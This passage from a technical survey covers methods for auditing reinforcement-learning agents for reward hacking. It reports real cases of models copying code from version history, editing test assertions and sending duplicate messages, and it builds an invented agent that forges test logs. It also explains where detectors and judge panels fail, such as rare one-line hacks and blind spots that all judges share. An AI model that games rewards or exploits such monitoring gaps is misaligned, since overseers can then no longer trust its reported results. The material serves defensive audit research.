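The two detectors with the lower figures were less precise than random flagging. Their precision was 0.43 and 0.45, while flagging at random would have given about 0.5 because about half of the test trajectories were anomalous. Advani attributes the poor results to the averaging, which dilutes the effect of a wrong step. His own model processes the steps in order and checks both whether they fit the task and whether they form a coherent sequence. It reached 0.92, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91.

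Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 5% of valid plans. At the same rates, it would flag about 1,000 honest trajectories in the invented batch along with 18 of the forged logs, a precision of less than 2%. Precision may be even lower in an audit, since a misplaced step is probably easier to recognise than a strategy that training has rewarded for looking right.

Other tests share these limitations. *TrajAD* (2026) also creates its anomalies by altering good trajectories, and reports that general-purpose language models struggle to detect them and that a specially trained detector does better. *OpenClawBench* (2026) observes that earlier benchmarks left out anomalies that arise naturally in real agent sessions, and collects some. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 11 detectors that work on agents' records. In the test sets that mixed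 normal and anomalous cases, between 16.5% and 86.3% of cases were anomalous, and no study varied the proportion. The reported precision is therefore a poor guide to how precisely these detectors would flag a strategy present in 0.1% of trajectories.

### Hacks that differ by one line

A hack is hardest to find when the trajectory differs from honest work in only one line, as a run with a forged log might. A distance adds up differences in every direction of the embedding space, so ordinary variation in the rest of the trajectory can hide the difference made by that line.

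A simple model shows how much. Suppose honest trajectories form a bell-shaped cloud in d independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their squared distance from the centre averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). A hack that shifts a trajectory by δ in one direction adds δ² on average. For about half of the hacks to pass a 1% cut, δ must be roughly:

| Directions in the distance | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
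|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10 |

Auditors could detect a moderate shift if they knew which direction to measure, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows why they usually can't know. In its image experiments, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for one kind made other kinds harder to recognise.

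Sometimes no direction in feature space separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training task didn't require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In *AegisUI*, an isolation forest similarly missed malicious interfaces in which only one or two button labels had been changed.

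Measures of overall change have the same weakness. During training, developers often track how far the agent's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that this distance does not show the direction of the change, so a model can take advantage of an easily exploited flaw while the distance barely changes.

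Auditors can reduce the problem by computing several scores on small groups of features instead of one score on everything. A score on tool-call counts alone, for example, could rank the forged logs high even if their full embeddings looked ordinary. But each additional score takes up some of the auditors' reading time, and no score helps find a hack that its features don't record.

### What fills the top of the list

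*Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes outliers from anomalies. An outlier is a record to which a model assigns low probability, while an anomaly comes from a different process than the ordinary data. Novelty scores find outliers, most of which are of no interest to an auditor.

Crashed runs get high distance scores, just as they rank high in core-set selection. Very short and very long runs also score high, because length affects many features. Advani's model, for example, lost precision on plans of more than ten steps because it reconstructed long plans poorly even when they were valid. Runs from a new task can also score high, because the task brings new vocabulary to every step. If 1% of the invented batch came from a project the developers had just added, those 200 trajectories could fill the reading list. When Zhong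 and colleagues ordered actions on ImpossibleBench by distance alone, a reviewer would have needed an average of 149 reads to reach the first confirmed hack, compared with 91 in random order.

Scoring within each task removes much of the effect of vocabulary. A team can compare each trajectory's score with others from the same task:

s′(x) = (s(x) − mean for the task) / (standard deviation for the task)

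Spreading 2,000 reviewed trajectories over 100 projects leaves only 20 for each, so the mean and standard deviation can come from the current batch instead. But if most attempts at a task share a hack, it will look normal for that task. In related work, Advani trained an encoder to match tasks with suitable plans. The encoder raised F1 to about 0.82 but transferred badly between plans in different formats.

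Known artefacts are easier to handle. A team can filter out crashed runs before scoring, as it would before core-set selection, then group the remaining runs by length and rank each run within its group.

Even after this cleaning, auditors should not spend every read at the top of the list, because the score may rank the new strategy in the middle. They can divide the ranking into bands and draw at random from each. One way to divide 200 reads would be:

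| Band | Trajectories | Reads | Chance of reading a forged log if all 20 are in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 200 | 100 | over 99.9% |
| Next 9% | 1,800 | 60 | 49% |
| Remaining 90% | 18,000 | 40 | 4% |

Reviewers who read only the top 200 would miss any forged logs in the second band. When the score works well, they lose little by halving the reads at the top, since 100 reads would almost certainly include at least one forged log even if there were only ten there. They can also use the random draws to estimate how much the score misses. If the second band regularly contains more hacks than the first, the ranking isn't helping.

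### When the reference grows old

As the agent improves, it uses new tools and finishes tasks that it once abandoned. Almost every new trajectory then lies farther from those the auditors read months earlier, and a fixed distance threshold no longer separates unusual trajectories from ordinary ones.

Suppose ordinary scores follow a bell curve and the team sets its threshold to flag 1% of them. If training raises all the scores by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 9% of ordinary trajectories. If it raises them by two, the threshold flags 37%, or about 7,400 in the invented batch. Even if all 20 forged logs are also flagged, precision is only 0.3%.

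Flagging the 200 highest-scoring trajectories in each batch, whatever their scores, keeps the list short enough to read but doesn't fix the ranking. If the agent's honest work has drifted from the reference by more than a forged log differs from honest work, the list will mostly contain trajectories that show the agent's newest legitimate skills. Pan and colleagues' method has the same limitation, since a much better agent would also act differently from the method's trusted agent.

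The remedy is to keep adding recently reviewed trajectories to the reference. Each checkpoint's random reads suit this well because they show current ordinary behaviour. Adding the whole unread batch would be a mistake, because the 20 forged logs would then have one another as close neighbours and look familiar. Old reviewed trajectories are worth keeping for the nearest-neighbour score because they don't distort it. For Mahalanobis distance, they widen the fitted distribution and shift its centre, so a team may need to fit the distribution to recent reads only.

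A team can measure the drift by recording the median score of its random reads at every checkpoint, before adding them to the reference. A steady rise suggests gradual change. If the score jumps suddenly, the team should check the scaffold and the task mix before concluding that the agent has a new strategy. There is little published evidence on how quickly a reference goes out of date. Of the 11 studies covered in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, eight tested drift only in a limited form, such as unseen tasks or a different prompt style, and three did not test it.

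### Learning from "unusual but harmless"

Suppose an auditor reads a crashed run and marks it "unusual but harmless". With an ordinary novelty score, the run joins the reviewed set, but the verdict has no effect on the scores. Active anomaly discovery uses the verdict to re-rank all the remaining runs. Das and colleagues applied it to the isolation forest.

Each tree in the forest splits the data at random. It picks a feature and a threshold, divides the records, and continues until every record is alone. An isolated record usually ends up alone after few splits. The points where records divide or come to rest are called nodes, and the score is a weighted sum over them:

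score(x) = Σ_v w_v z_v(x)

Here z_v(x) is 1 if record x passes through node v and 0 otherwise. All the weights start out equal and negative, so records with short paths get the highest scores. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Show the reviewer the unread record with the highest score.
2. Record the verdict, either anomaly or ordinary.
3. Adjust the weights so that confirmed anomalies score above a chosen level and ordinary records score below it.
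4. Score every record again.

Das and colleagues set the level at the score of the record 3% of the way down the ranking. They set a much larger penalty for a confirmed anomaly scoring below the level than for an ordinary record scoring above it, and added a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values. In the invented example, marking one crash as harmless would lower the weights of the nodes it passed through. Other crashes that share those nodes would then drop down the list, and other trajectories would move up.

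On eight datasets, with simulated reviewers who read 60 or 100 records, the method never found fewer anomalies than the plain isolation forest and sometimes found twice as many. In the dataset where anomalies were rarest, they made up about 0.9% of the records, nine times the share of the forged logs. The method gains most from confirmed anomalies, which direct the search toward others. Until an auditor finds the first forged log, the verdicts can only move the search away from harmless regions.

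Astronomers have used the method on real surveys, where instrument errors cause problems much as crashed runs do in an audit. In *Supernova search with active learning in ZTF DR3* (2022), experts judged 30 objects in each field of the sky and marked everything that did not look like a supernova as uninteresting. The experts in *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection* (2024) labelled image artefacts as ordinary so the algorithm would learn to avoid them. *SNAD* (2026) describes Coniferest, a Python library that includes the algorithm, so an audit team would not have to write its own.

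A wrong verdict does more damage here than in ordinary reading. If an auditor mistakes a forged log for a real one and marks it harmless, the other 19 will probably drop in the ranking too. Verdicts also depend on the auditor. *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) covers a system that periodically retrains its ranking from experts' feedback. It reports that experts differ on what counts as an anomaly, and describes plans for a separate model for each expert. An audit team needs one shared ranking, so it should agree on what "harmless" means and have a second auditor confirm the verdict before it affects the weights.

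Das and colleagues warn that setting one of their parameters too high concentrates the search where anomalies have already turned up and discourages exploration. After finding the first forged log, an audit could use its remaining reads on the other 19 and miss a different strategy. Feedback also can't separate trajectories that the features don't distinguish, because the trees stay fixed and only their weights change. If a forged log and an honest one pass through the same nodes, they will have the same score after any number of verdicts. Disagreement between judges might still separate them, although Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a label is not the same as unfamiliarity.

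## Comparing a checkpoint with earlier ones or with other models

A novelty score can rank crashed runs high at every checkpoint, even if the agent crashes no more often than before. Comparing two groups of runs avoids this. Suppose crashes make up 1% of actions in both the latest checkpoint and an earlier one, while a strategy rises from almost none to 1%. Subtracting the earlier shares from the latest ones gives zero for crashes and nearly 1% for the strategy. The density difference applies the same subtraction to behaviour that nobody has categorised, by estimating how densely each group fills each part of the embedding space.

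### Calculating the density difference

Hodoscope, the tool by Zhong and colleagues, starts with an embedding of an intent-level summary for each action. It places the actions from every group on a single map using t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two while trying to keep close neighbours together. To keep large groups from dominating the map, it duplicates actions from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size, then discards the duplicates once the map is complete.

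The next step estimates how crowded the map is at each point. The tool replaces every action with a small bell-shaped hill and averages the hills within each group:

f_g(p) = (1/n_g) Σ_i K_h(p − x_i)

Here x_i is the position of one of the n_g actions in group g, and K_h is a bell curve of width h. A standard formula, Scott's rule, sets the width to 1.06 × σ × n_g^(−1/5), where σ is the smaller of the standard deviations along the map's two axes. With K groups, the density difference for group g at point p is

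Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] Σ_{g′ ≠ g} f_g′(p)

A positive value means the behaviour at p is more common in group g than in the other groups on average. Hodoscope colours these areas red, and a reviewer can click any point to read the action.

The formula subtracts densities instead of dividing them, so a slight increase in a routine behaviour can outweigh a rare new strategy. Suppose the invented batch has one point per trajectory, and both axes of the map have a standard deviation of 1. Then h is about 0.15. If the 20 forged logs all lie at almost the same spot, they add 0.001/(2πh²), or about 0.007, to the density there. Now suppose a routine behaviour spreads over a patch with a standard deviation of 0.3 and grows from 10% to 11% of the batch. This growth adds 0.01/(2π(0.3² + h²)), or about 0.014, to the density at the patch's centre, so the routine behaviour would look twice as distinctive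 as the forged logs.

Dividing one density by the other, as the classifier's log-odds in the previous section do, would favour the forged logs. But ratios are unreliable where data are sparse, because a single stray action can make the ratio enormous if the other group has nothing nearby.

### Ranking the actions

A reviewer can explore the map freely or follow a ranked list. In the tool's documentation, Zhong and colleagues recommend the map for people and the list for automated pipelines. The list combines the density difference with the distance rule from greedy k-center selection:

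1. Calculate Δ_g at the position of every action in the group.
2. Turn each difference into a weight w. A difference of zero gets 0.1, the largest positive difference gets 1, and the most negative gets 0, with the rest in proportion.
3. Pick the action with the highest weight.
4. Multiply each remaining action's weight by its distance to the nearest action already picked, and pick the highest product.
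5. Repeat step 4 until the list is long enough.

In symbols, the product in step 4 is

score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) × min_{j ∈ S} ‖x_i − x_j‖

where S is the set of actions already picked. The following invented example places five actions along one line to keep the distances simple:

| Action | Position | Weight | Score after the first pick | Score after the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged log A | 0 | 1.0 | picked | picked |
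| Forged log B | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| New debugging command | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | picked |
| Crash | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reading a file | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Greedy k-center selection would have picked the crash second because it is the farthest away. Here it comes third, after a new but legitimate debugging command. The second forged log comes fourth despite its high weight, because it lies next to the first. A reviewer therefore sees one example of each distinctive behaviour before any is repeated. However, a reviewer who fails to recognise the first forged log may have to read much further before seeing another.

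### What the comparison found

Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on three collections totaling more than 63,000 actions. They made the new discovery in Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. They compared 15 models and noticed that MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual cluster of commands that read the project's version history. The benchmark had left the original code in that history, so the agent could copy it back.

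OpenHands, which develops coding agents and ranks models, fixed the flaw by giving agents a copy of each project without its earlier history. It then ran the benchmark again, with the following results from Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
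| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence that MiniMax-M2.5 copied from the history is strong, because its score fell sharply after the fix, its runtime nearly quadrupled, and reviewers had seen the copying in its trajectories. Neubig suggests that the other four models also used the history to some extent, but the scores alone are weak evidence for that. Every score is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the test had only 16 tasks. If so, each of the four models solved just two fewer tasks after the fix, which could happen by chance on a second attempt. DeepSeek's model also ran faster after the fix, although losing a shortcut should have slowed it down.

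In the other two collections, the exploits were already known. One was an evaluation of the coding model iQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. Outdated software images exposed future fixes in the version history. Compared with four other models, iQuest had a distinctive cluster of "git log" commands, which list past changes and made up 2.0% of its 4,006 actions.

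The remaining collection compared GPT-5's work on ordinary SWE-bench tasks with its work on the unsolvable tasks in ImpossibleBench. The map showed several kinds of hack in separate clusters: edited test assertions, special cases written to satisfy a test, and hidden variables that changed the program's behaviour between calls. Reviewers had to inspect 12 actions to find them all, more than for either of the other two collections. Each investigation took less than ten minutes. The result is encouraging, but two of Hodoscope's three authors had also created ImpossibleBench, so they already knew what its hacks looked like.

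### An exploit that looked routine

Claude Opus 4.6, shown a single "git log" command, dismissed the iQuest exploit as routine until Zhong and colleagues described it. The test used only one trajectory, and its description of the exploit practically gave away the answer, so it doesn't show how much help a judge needs.

Claude's first verdict was reasonable given what it had seen, since honest programmers often read a project's history. The behavior was suspicious because one model did it much more than the others, and the judge could not see that from one action.

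Deshpande and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 4.5 judged trajectories one at a time, everything it flagged was a hack, but it missed a large share of the hacks. When it judged ten together, its detection score rose by 34 percentage points, the largest improvement of any model they tested.

They also read 34 trajectories for each judge to find out why it made mistakes. Judges often excused a hack because the user in the trajectory had accepted the work, or because the agent had openly described what it was doing. They also mistook deliberately poor solutions for bad engineering, and a more explicit prompt did not fix this. Telling a judge what to look for may therefore work for a specific command like "git log" but fail for hacks that resemble careless work.

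### How many actions before the first hack

Zhong and colleagues measured how much reading the method saves by counting the actions a reviewer would read, in ranked order, before reaching the first confirmed hack. This count is the rank to first hit. They identified hacks with fixed rules, such as counting any edit to a test file on ImpossibleBench as a hack. Each figure below is the mean of ten trials, each using a random half of the actions and a new map.

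| Ordering | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Weaker summariser and encoder | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, tuned | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method reached a hack 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. But its central idea, comparing groups, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. Without the comparison, the method favors crowded areas of the target group's own map, and it did almost as well on the other two collections. Hacks in those collections were common enough to form dense clusters, so a reviewer could find them without a second group. On ImpossibleBench, the rank without comparison also varied widely between trials, with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 72.

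Choosing by distance alone did worse than choosing at random. According to the paper's text, this happened on two of the three collections, but the mean ranks in its table are worse on all three. The results varied so much between trials that any one of these gaps could be due to chance. Still, all three gaps are in the same direction, as one would expect if choosing by distance favours isolated oddities.

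In the HDBSCAN version, Zhong and colleagues also compared groups, clustering the other groups' actions and then ranking the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. This ranking can't distinguish an isolated oddity from a member of a tight new cluster, because both fit the other groups' clusters badly. The researchers used the known hacks to choose the minimum cluster size for each collection, and the best values were 128, 256 and 2. An auditor looking for an unknown strategy could not tune the method this way and would probably get worse results.

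Summaries mattered most for iQuest, where the rank went from 3 to 31 without them. The quality of the models mattered little. The ranks stayed between 2 and 4 with weaker models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini for the summaries and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large for the embeddings. This is useful because summarising accounts for most of the cost, which was about $35 for the iQuest comparison with the default models. A team comparing checkpoints pays to summarise each batch only once, because it can reuse the old summaries and embeddings and redo only the map.

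### Why an audit would be harder

Random reading provides a check on how difficult these tests were. If a share p of actions are hacks, a reviewer reading at random meets the first one after about 1/p reads:

| Collection | Hacks among the target group's actions | 1/p | Measured random rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 163 of 940 (17.3%) | 6 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 297 of 26,375 (1.1%) | 89 | 91 |
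| iQuest on SWE-bench | 132 of 4,006 (3.3%) | 30 | 29 |

The figures match, and they show that none of the hacks was very rare. The forged logs in the invented example, at 0.002% of actions, are more than 500 times rarer than the rarest behaviour in these tests. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaviour confined to a few trajectories may not form a visible cluster.

The hacks were even more common when counted per trajectory. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) reports that GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. An auditor who read whole trajectories from that version at random would need to read about two, on average, to find a hack. Hodoscope would still save time, because the actions before the first hit contained about 5% as much text as an average transcript. But that figure leaves out the surrounding steps, which a reviewer often has to read to understand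 an action, as the "git log" example shows.

The ranks also apply only when the reviewer already knows which group to examine. A reviewer with no suspicions about any of the 15 models on Commit0 might read the first action on each model's list, and could read 14 actions before reaching the one from MiniMax-M2.5. This is less of a problem when comparing checkpoints, since the latest checkpoint is the obvious one to examine.

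The fixed rules make the method look slightly worse than it is, because a reviewer might have recognised an earlier action that the rules did not cover, but they also count hits that a reviewer might have overlooked. The first 20 actions on the list averaged 1.3 hits for iQuest and 1.2 for ImpossibleBench, so a reviewer who missed the first hit might not see another among them. Twenty randomly chosen actions would have averaged 0.7 and 0.2 hits, respectively.

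Finally, the groups were different models or task conditions. Successive checkpoints of one agent are usually much more alike. This should reduce the number of irrelevant differences, but a new strategy may also have had little time to grow.

### Comparing checkpoints and training runs

The published work closest to a checkpoint audit is Yan and colleagues' study of Diplomacy training. They correlated each sparse-autoencoder feature with the training step across 25 steps, rather than comparing two checkpoints. Because this method uses the whole history, it can detect a gradual rise that would look negligible from one step to the next.

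One rising feature corresponded to sending duplicate messages. The agent received 0.02 points for each message during certain phases of the game, so it had learned to repeat itself. While investigating, the researchers found that it had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. Keyword searches confirmed both trends. Comparisons over time can therefore lead auditors to behaviour that they would have no reason to check based on the reward alone.

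They also compared this run with one that had failed to improve. From step 6, three steps before the average rewards separated, a simple classifier using 20 selected features could distinguish the two runs' trajectories with an AUROC of at least 0.8. Most of the difference came from one feature, the correct use of a tool that ends a phase of the game, which only the model in the successful run had learned. This result comes from a single pair of runs. Two runs can also differ in many ways that don't affect performance, so a classifier's success is not a warning sign by itself.

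The failed run stood out because of actions it didn't take, which a ranked list of its actions would not show. Auditors should therefore also check which actions were more common in the earlier group. In the invented example, if forged logs became common, genuine test commands would become rarer, and auditors could notice the decline even if every forged log looked normal.

Auditors also need to check whether a difference is real. Three Diplomacy experts rated the language-model summariser's descriptions the most helpful, yet most of those descriptions did not help judges tell early excerpts from late ones. Counting how often a described behaviour occurs in fresh trajectories from both groups is safer than relying on how convincing the description sounds.

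Chance and repetition can also produce false differences. The density difference is not a statistical test, but a team can see how large chance differences get by randomly splitting one checkpoint's trajectories into two halves and comparing them. Each trajectory's actions should stay in the same half, because they are not independent. Repetition is a problem when a run gets stuck in a loop. If one trajectory issued the same strange command 500 times, those actions would form a cluster 25 times as large as the cluster of 20 forged logs. Giving every trajectory the same total weight would reduce this effect.

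### Comparing with the starting model

Another natural reference is the model from which reinforcement learning began, since it should lack any strategy that training created. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of comparison on models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on chosen examples. They gave each model and its original version the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In one method, a language model described how each pair of responses differed, then the researchers clustered the descriptions and summarised each cluster as a hypothesis. The other method compared sparse-autoencoder features. A judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

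One of the models had been fine-tuned on examples of risky financial advice, and both methods found that it gave harmful advice more generally. For the language-model version of this hypothesis, the judge found a difference in only 3.4% of the new pairs (about 17 of 500), but it always attributed the behavior to the fine-tuned model. Comparing responses to the same prompt probably helped, because it removed differences in subject matter. Agents can be compared similarly if both versions attempt the same tasks, although their actions soon diverge and no longer form matching pairs.

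Both methods failed on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Instead, they reported side effects of the fine-tuning: shorter answers and lower quality. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the responses, largely because few of the prompts gave the model a chance to express it. Kempf and colleagues recommend choosing prompts that suit the behaviour of interest, but auditors looking for an unknown strategy can't know which prompts those are. Kempf and colleagues also say that these methods have had too little testing to serve as a safety audit on their own.

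*Diff Mining* (2026) compares two models' logits, the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token before it chooses one. A developer needs access to both models to do this. A token can become much more likely and still rarely appear, so logits may reveal a change that the outputs don't show, even on text unrelated to the new behaviour. In a test on models with hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. The method produces a list of tokens rather than trajectories, so an audit team would still have to search the batch for related behaviour.

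### Choosing the comparison group

Comparing two groups won't reveal a strategy that is equally common in both. This nearly happened with Commit0, if Neubig is right that several models copied from the history. The cluster was visible on the map because MiniMax-M2.5 copied more often than the other 14 models.

A team can compare a training run with several other reference groups. According to the documentation by Zhong and colleagues, Hodoscope can group actions by any label attached to the trajectories, so the team could use the checkpoint number, the model or the score.

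| Reference group | What stands out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Previous checkpoint | Sudden changes | Slow growth and strategies at a constant rate |
| Several older checkpoints | Gradual growth | Strategies that have been equally common throughout |
| Starting model | Everything that training changed | Strategies the starting model already used as often |
| Another developer's model | Habits common to all the team's checkpoints | Exploits that both models use equally |
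| Same checkpoint on altered tasks | Behaviour that depends on the alteration | Behaviour that occurs on both versions |
| Low-scoring runs from the same checkpoint | Behaviour associated with high reward | Strategies equally common at high and low scores |

Comparing with the previous checkpoint gives the shortest list of differences, because little else has changed, but it is a poor way to detect a strategy that grows steadily. Suppose the rate of forged logs doubles at every checkpoint and has just reached 0.1%. The rate at the previous checkpoint was 0.05%, so the difference is only 0.05 percentage points. The average over the ten previous checkpoints is about 0.01%, which gives a difference of 0.09 points, but this comparison also picks up ten checkpoints of legitimate improvement. Comparing with the starting model picks up even more unrelated changes, since almost everything a capable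 agent does may differ from what it did before training.

If the agent has forged logs at a constant 0.1% since before training, comparing it with earlier checkpoints will not help. Comparing it with another developer's model might help if that model does not forge logs, but differences in style would fill much of the list. It is simpler to compare scores within the checkpoint. If all 20 forged logs are among the 4,000 trajectories with the highest scores, they make up 0.5% of that group and none of the rest. That difference is larger than any comparison of whole checkpoints could give, but 0.5% is still less than half the share of hacks among the ImpossibleBench actions.

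Altered tasks are the most selective choice when a team can make them. On the impossible versions of the SWE-bench tasks, any passing result had to come from a hack. For the invented agent, the developers could include some tasks whose tests can't be passed honestly, then compare its actions on those and on ordinary tasks. Forged logs would probably be more common on the impossible tasks. But an agent that forges logs to save effort, rather than because it is stuck, might do so equally often on both.

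Both groups should attempt the same tasks with the same tools and scaffold, whatever the reference group is. Otherwise, a new project or a renamed command could produce the largest difference on the map. When comparing with earlier checkpoints, the simplest approach is to set aside a fixed collection of tasks and run every checkpoint on it. That collection will miss strategies that only work on newer tasks, so the team also needs to compare the regular training batches, even though some of the differences they find there will be irrelevant.

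## Choosing by reward or disagreement, and what each method misses

Auditors can use the reward to split runs into high-scoring and low-scoring groups for comparison. They can also use it to pick individual trajectories, since strategies that earn high reward tend to spread. Another method is to pick runs on which judges disagree, because when two judges give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. Neither method needs embeddings. The rewards already exist, and a panel of judges takes a few extra model calls per trajectory.

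### Choosing by reward

The simplest version is to read the trajectories with the highest reward, but many may tie for the top score. If all 20 forged logs in the invented example are among 4,000 trajectories with full marks, 200 random reads from that group have a 63% chance of including at least one, compared with 18% for 200 reads from the whole batch. If only 400 trajectories had full marks, finding at least one would be almost certain. The advantage shrinks as the agent improves and more of its honest work gets full marks.

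*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on training a 35-billion-parameter language model, warns that choosing training examples by reward or pass rate can promote exploits as examples of good work. For the same reason, high-reward trajectories are a good place to look for exploits. The developers' latest audit covered 4,352 trajectories and confirmed four hacks (0.09%), all from repeated attempts at a single task. A random sample of 200 trajectories would have had about a 17% chance of including at least one. If hacks often cluster in a few defective tasks, auditors should sample high-reward trajectories from as many tasks as possible.

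Auditors can also look for sudden rises in reward by comparing each task's average with its average at earlier checkpoints, then reading trajectories from the tasks where it has jumped. An agent that failed a task for ten checkpoints and now passes every time has learned either to do the task or to fake success. Rare strategies are harder to find this way. If the agent makes eight attempts at a task and forges the log in one, the forgery raises the task's average by at most an eighth of the reward range.

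After finding a suspicious rise, auditors will want to know when the behaviour began. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent search saved checkpoints for the onset of hacking. In its three successful cases, the agent surveyed the whole run, picked a candidate behaviour, found an interval in which it appeared, and narrowed it. The researchers suggest a similar routine for human auditors. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can reveal a hack, but auditors may then mistake when it became obvious for when it emerged. Most of the successes involved visible shortcuts such as stock phrases or templates, so subtler hacks may be harder to date.

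A third option is the gap between the training judge and a frozen judge, which the developers keep unchanged and never use for training. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, where a score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise, the gap is

J_train − J_frozen = (B_train − B_frozen) + (ε_train − ε_frozen)

Taking the gap between the two judges' scores cancels true quality, so excellent honest work no longer fills the top of the list. It also cancels any bias the judges share. An exact copy of the training judge would therefore be useless unless the developers later changed the original. The frozen judge needs a different model, a different rubric or additional evidence, such as the machine's process log. The gap is also noisier than either score. If the two judges' noise is independent and equally large, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of either judge's.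 Wang and colleagues used a similar gap to estimate when hacking began. That is easier than choosing single trajectories because averaging over many outputs removes most of the noise.

Before ranking by reward, auditors should check whether the training system has already corrected it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a system for training two language models in which an automated grader sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. Ranking by the corrected reward would move those hacks to the bottom, leaving auditors more time to look for hacks that the grader missed. The developers report that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training, but this figure excludes any that the grader failed to recognise. They also audit trajectories offline throughout training, because the agent may discover shortcuts that earlier screening did not find.

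### Choosing by disagreement

Suppose several judges each pass or fail a trajectory, and a fraction p of them pass it. The variance of their votes is

p(1 − p)

The variance of the judges' binary votes is zero when they all agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a 3–2 split gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Auditors using this rule read the trajectories with the highest variance first.

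In the invented example, suppose four judges accept each forged log and the fifth notices that no tests ran, so the variance of their verdicts is 0.16. Honest runs could easily rank higher. If each judge independently fails 5% of good runs, about 450 of the 20,000 trajectories will split 3–2 by chance, and another 4,000 or so will split 4–1. The 3–2 splits would use up all 200 reads before the auditors reached any forged logs.

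Repeated votes could reduce this noise. If each judge voted three times, with independent errors, and the auditors used its majority verdict, only about 10 honest runs would split 3–2 and about 700 would split 4–1. The auditors would then almost certainly read a forged log, but each trajectory would need 15 model calls. Real judges are unlikely to make independent errors, though, because a judge that misreads a run once will probably misread it again.

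Different judges also make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

which matches their estimate. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when these came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested whether disagreement among models follows disagreement among people about what a sentence implies, and found that correlated errors severely limited the match.

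When every judge makes the same mistake, the variance is zero and the trajectory goes to the bottom of the list. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. Auditors can do this by running the whole panel on their confirmed hacks and counting how many every judge passed. If the panel unanimously passed 12 of 30, for example, adding more judges of the same kind would probably help less than giving one judge new evidence.

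### Which method finds which strategy

The table compares these methods with novelty scoring in four cases.

| Case | Highest reward | Disagreement | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and highly rewarded | Finds it if few honest runs score as high | Finds it if some judges reject it | Finds it if its features are unusual |
| New and not yet rewarded | Misses it | Finds it only if some judges accept it | Finds it if its features are unusual |
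| Familiar but newly over-rewarded | Finds it, especially by looking for sudden rises | Finds it if the other judges have not changed in the same way | Misses it |
| New, but every judge scores it alike because of a shared blind spot | Finds it only if the shared score is high | Misses it | Finds it if its features are unusual |

The forged log is an example of the first case. An example of the second would be the invented agent trying to edit the judge's instructions and failing because it lacks permission. The attempt would earn no reward, but the auditors would want to know about it before someone changes the permissions.

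For the third case, suppose the agent has always ended its runs with a confident summary, and the developers switch to a judge that scores such summaries higher. The auditors have read hundreds of these summaries, so a novelty score would rank them as ordinary. Comparing the new judge's scores with those of a frozen copy of the old one would reveal the change before the summaries became longer or more common.

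The forged log moves from the first case to the fourth if no judge sees the process log and all of them accept the forgery. Disagreement and the gap between judges are then both close to zero, but the forged logs are still among the 4,000 trajectories with full marks. An auditor who reads the highest-scoring runs can find them even if every judge is wrong, because the judges' mistake gave them full marks. The difficulty is that thousands of honest runs earned full marks too.

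### Experiments on choosing questions for a teacher

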